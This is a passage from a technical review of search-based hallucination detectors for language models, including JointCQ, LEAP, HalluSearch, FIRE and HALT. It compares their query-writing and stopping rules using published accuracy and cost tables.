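A second set of scores, which leaves out sentences without a verdict, shows that the judge accepted as correct about two-thirds of the 50 sentences that the claim searches missed and reached no verdict on the rest. This is easier to explain if the snippets seemed to support the false claims than if they were irrelevant, since the prompt tells the judge to reject a claim if the snippets are relevant but do not support it.

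The test still does not isolate the effect of including the doubtful detail in the query. A claim is also a statement rather than a question, and it is often longer than the generated query. Either difference could affect Google's results. An entity-specific question for each claim would have been a better comparison.

### JointCQ against other detectors

Xu and colleagues also scored 1,000 whole answers from ANAH and 206 from HalluQA, a Chinese benchmark. FacTool and HaluAgent are earlier detectors that use search and other tools. The two general models judged the answers directly from a prompt.

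| Detector | ANAH accuracy | ANAH F1 | HalluQA accuracy | HalluQA F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JointCQ | 74.2 | 77.3 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| FacTool | 71.4 | 76.9 | 56.8 | 46.7 |
| HaluAgent-13B | 70.0 | 69.3 | 78.2 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 66.6 | 60.5 | 72.8 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 61.4 | 51.6 | 76.7 | 74.2 |

JointCQ's lead over FacTool on ANAH is small, and its accuracy lead over HaluAgent on HalluQA is five answers. It also made fewer searches per verdict (1, compared with 2 for FacTool and 1.38 for HaluAgent) and fewer model calls per answer (4.9, compared with 13.4 for FacTool and 5.2 for HaluAgent). Checking 200 answers took ten minutes on four H100 chips, and half of that time was spent waiting for search results.

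The judge agreed with human annotators on 91.4% of 93 claims when both saw the same snippets. Xu and colleagues conclude that the earlier steps, including the query, now limit accuracy. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and the judge and annotators could agree on what the snippets support even if the snippets were wrong.

### Correcting the plan before the search

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?*, trained small models to plan a check before carrying it out. In their system, LEAP, a planner writes a strategy and a critic predicts how well it will work. If the predicted score is below zero, the planner revises the strategy. Another component then executes the strategy, using web search, a calculator and other tools.

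LEAP's published prompts contain no instruction on whether a search should repeat the doubtful detail. The correction also comes before the first search, so it can't take into account pages about the wrong person. However, the component that runs the search reads each result before its next step and could change the query then.

The paper's worked example improves a query in a different way. The answer under test discusses three legal concepts and wrongly applies "attempted murder" to an accidental death. HaluAgent searched for the whole claim, found only general information, and accepted it. LEAP revised its plan, checked the legal elements of each crime separately, and found the error. It still included the doubtful term "attempted murder" in a search, but it looked for the term's meaning and left out the accident.

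Bao and colleagues report results separately for hallucinated and correct answers. MMLU-Pro consists of difficult exam questions, and XTRUST tests trustworthiness. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Model | HaluAgent TPR | HaluAgent TNR | LEAP TPR | LEAP TNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Qwen 7B | 73.3 | 67.8 | 78.8 | 69.7 |
| HaluEval | Llama 8B | 77.0 | 62.6 | 76.7 | 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen 7B | 51.0 | 59.1 | 85.9 | 51.2 |
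| MMLU-Pro | Llama 8B | 46.4 | 68.9 | 81.8 | 43.7 |
| XTRUST | Qwen 7B | 76.1 | 50.5 | 80.7 | 50.9 |
| XTRUST | Llama 8B | 60.0 | 66.0 | 70.5 | 59.8 |

LEAP's clearest gains were on exam questions, where reasoning matters more than finding a page. It also raised more false alarms on them, especially with Llama, which rejected more than half of the correct answers. On HaluEval, the benchmark that supplied the answers KnowHalu checked, LEAP made little difference with Llama and gained a few points with Qwen. It took 18.5 seconds per answer on average, compared with 12.3 for HaluAgent.

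None of these results measures the effect of query wording. One ablation is meant to replace LEAP's planning with a fixed procedure, but all six of its scores are identical to HaluAgent's, so it appears to compare two whole systems. Turning off only the correction step lowered LEAP's F1 score on MMLU-Pro from 75.3 to 71.6.

### Taking the query from the user's question

A detector can keep the model's errors out of the search by writing the query without using the answer. Two entries in the SemEval-2025 competition did this. The task was to mark the hallucinated characters in a model's short answer. The main score, intersection over union (IoU), divides the number of characters that both the system and the human annotators marked by the number that either marked.

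In *HalluRAG-RUG at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, Abdi, Hassani and colleagues (2025) extracted the named entities from the user's prompt and looked them up on Wikipedia. One prompt was a question about what Petra van Staveren had won a gold medal for. The model's answer misspelled her surname and had her winning silver in Beijing in 2008. Because the search terms came from the prompt, they contained neither the misspelling nor Beijing.

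The system nevertheless marked almost the whole sentence, including parts that were correct. When another answer gave the wrong year for Chance the Rapper's debut, the system marked every word. On the validation data, it found 96% of the hallucinated text, but only 30% of what it marked was hallucinated. It placed 33rd of 41 with an IoU of 0.309, below the 0.349 that a program would get by marking everything. Abdi and colleagues blame their method of selecting and merging the marked text. They do not report how often the search found the right page, so the low rank is not evidence against searching by entity.

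HalluSearch did much better than HalluRAG-RUG with a similar source for its queries. Abdallah and El-Beltagy (2025), in *HalluSearch at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used GPT-4o to split each answer into claims, then searched Google with the user's original question, preferring results from Wikipedia. The system came fourth in English, with an IoU of 0.566. Its judge was much stronger than HalluRAG-RUG's Llama 3 8B, so the difference in rank cannot be credited to the query either.

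If its first search returns nothing, HalluSearch tries keywords. A French user asked what the town of Kaspiisk was called when it was founded, misspelling *ville* as "vile". Google found nothing, so the system searched for "vile Kaspiisk création", which kept the misspelling and also failed. GPT-4o then wrote a passage from memory to serve as evidence. Abdallah and El-Beltagy warn that such passages may contain new hallucinations. They also report more trouble finding evidence in languages with few online sources, such as Basque and Farsi.

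The user's question works as a generic query when the doubtful detail in the answer is what the user asked for. It works less well for long answers. A request for a composer's biography does not mention the prizes, teachers and dates the model will include, so a detector still has to write separate queries for those. A question with a false premise also brings the user's error into the search.

### Deciding when to stop searching

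SAFE (2024) always runs five searches per claim. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) instead gives a language model the claim and the evidence so far at each step, and the model returns either a verdict or one more query. The model has no evidence at the first step, so it can reach a verdict from memory alone. If it is still undecided at the search limit, a final prompt forces it to answer true or false.

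Xie and colleagues compared the two on 559 claims from three datasets. The TPR and TNR are percentages of claims, not of whole answers, and the costs cover model calls and searches for all 559 claims.

| Model | Checker | FacTool-QA TPR / TNR | FELM-WK TPR / TNR | BingCheck TPR / TNR | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | SAFE | 79 / 82 | 44 / 76 | 69 / 81 | $3.36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | FIRE | 59 / 88 | 44 / 82 | 67 / 91 | $0.34 |
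| GPT-4o-mini | FIRE, no search | 48 / 84 | 36 / 86 | 57 / 90 | $0.11 |
| GPT-4o | SAFE | 77 / 88 | 60 / 80 | 60 / 90 | $9.27 |
| GPT-4o | FIRE | 71 / 88 | 54 / 86 | 67 / 88 | $3.95 |
| GPT-4o | FIRE, no search | 54 / 87 | 55 / 86 | 64 / 91 | $1.70 |

With GPT-4o-mini, FIRE cost a tenth as much as SAFE. Its search bill implies about one search for every three claims, so it judged most of them from memory. This did little harm on BingCheck, but on FacTool-QA, which seems to contain less familiar facts, FIRE caught about 33 of the 56 false claims and SAFE caught about 44. Many of FIRE's extra misses were probably claims that the model accepted too early, although the two systems also use different prompts.

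Allowing the model to reason made it stop searching early more often. GPT-4o-mini judged most BingCheck claims without searching when it could write out its reasoning, but searched at least once for most of them when it had to answer directly.

Forcing FIRE to search does not clearly help. On a separate set of 631 claims, requiring at least one search raised the TPR from 74% to 78% and lowered the TNR from 84% to 81%, so FIRE caught about six more errors but rejected about 14 more true claims. The search cost nearly doubled. Xie and colleagues saw no benefit and suggest that extra results add noise.

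### Repairing a bad first query

Suppose a detector searches for "Did Joy Williams compose the score for 'Star Wars'?" and finds pages about the singer but none about the film. An iterative checker can use a model to read these results and then search for the composer of *Star Wars*. It runs the second search only when the first is not enough, whereas KnowHalu's combined queries run both from the start.

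Repairing a query depends on the model rewording it, and FIRE's prompt only requires a query that could bring new information. Xie and colleagues found that models often wrote nearly the same query again even when told to look for something new. Adding a prompt for more varied queries did not improve the results.

FIRE therefore stops when two consecutive queries or sets of results are very similar. In testing, this cut the search cost by a third with no loss of accuracy. But a model that keeps repeating a wrong name will also trigger the rule, and FIRE must then give a verdict based on pages about the wrong person. Later checkers also force a verdict. *MERMAID* (2026) alternates reasoning and search up to a step limit, then requires a judgement. *Generating Biomedical Fact-Checking Reports with RL-Enhanced Agentic Search* (2026) uses FIRE as a baseline with at most five steps and a true-or-false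 result. Without an "inconclusive" option, the output does not show that the search failed.

*AgentKGV* (2026) gives the model more specific guidance. It checks facts stored as a subject, a relation and an object. If a query finds nothing useful, the system rewords it, and if the results are partly relevant, it tries a better combination of the fact's components. For the *Star Wars* claim, it could search for the film and "composer" without Joy Williams, which is a generic query. The system also keeps a summary of past searches to avoid repeating them.

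It is harder for a detector to recover from search results that repeat the falsehood, because a page that supports the claim gives the model a reason to stop searching. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna relied on an outdated article to confirm that PayPal's former chief executive still held the job.

A stricter stopping rule helps in some cases. *HALT* (2026), which studies question-answering agents, lists the facts an answer should rest on and compares each retrieved sentence with them. By default, the search continues until every fact has a match, while a looser rule stops it when any fact does. If the facts were the title of the 1977 film and the name of its composer, the looser rule could stop the search once the title was matched. But HALT keeps the strongest match found so far for each fact, so a later contradiction cannot cancel a misleading match. If a detector used the doubtful claim itself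 as an expected fact and the claim was false, a page repeating it would count towards stopping.

### How much later searches recover

Usmanova and colleagues tested a second round of searching modelled on FIRE. It produced six more correct verdicts on 63 claims from the open web, but two fewer on 55 claims from climate posts, where accuracy fell from 60.0% to 56.4%. The second search also returned eight passages instead of three, so the gain may not come from a better query.

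Pavlíček and colleagues recorded whether later searches found evidence the first one missed. The table shows their results from searching all of Wikipedia for the two FEVER datasets and large web archives for AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims. The evidence column covers the 128 FEVER claims with annotated evidence.

| Method | Model calls per claim | Complete evidence reached the judge | Accuracy: FEVER / FEVER 2.0 / AVeriTeC |
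|---|---|---|---|
| One search with the claim | 1.0–1.1 | 109 | 62.0 / 57.0 / 36.0 |
| Follow-up searches if evidence is lacking | 2.3–2.7 | 110 | 65.0 / 55.9 / 34.0 |
| Planned questions with follow-ups | 4.6 | 112 | 63.0 / 57.0 / 37.0 |
| Agent that chooses its own searches | 7.7–10.9 | 85 | 66.0 / 51.6 / 42.0 |

The first search missed complete evidence for 19 claims, and follow-up searches only reduced that number to 18. The agent searched more than any other method but returned complete evidence for fewer claims than a single search did. On 714 further claims, the agent used almost nine model calls per claim and was 1.5 points less accurate than a single search, though that difference could be due to chance. In a rerun on a more stable server, follow-up searches gained one to four points.

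Another of their methods is closer to a chain of generic queries. To check where the founder of a company was born, its first question is who founded the company. It verifies the answer against a source and puts that name into the next question. Pavlíček and colleagues tried it only on the small collections, where it was 14 to 23 points less accurate than a single search. Much of the loss came from steps that the 9-billion-parameter model failed to complete in the required form. These counted as errors even when the judge went on to give a verdict, so the result is weak evidence about generic wording.

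Their re-ranker could also cancel the benefit of a better second query. After each search, it compares the collected passages with the original claim and keeps at most eight. If the claim contains a wrong name, pages that match that name may outrank a page found by a generic follow-up query. A detector could avoid this by ranking each passage against the query that found it.
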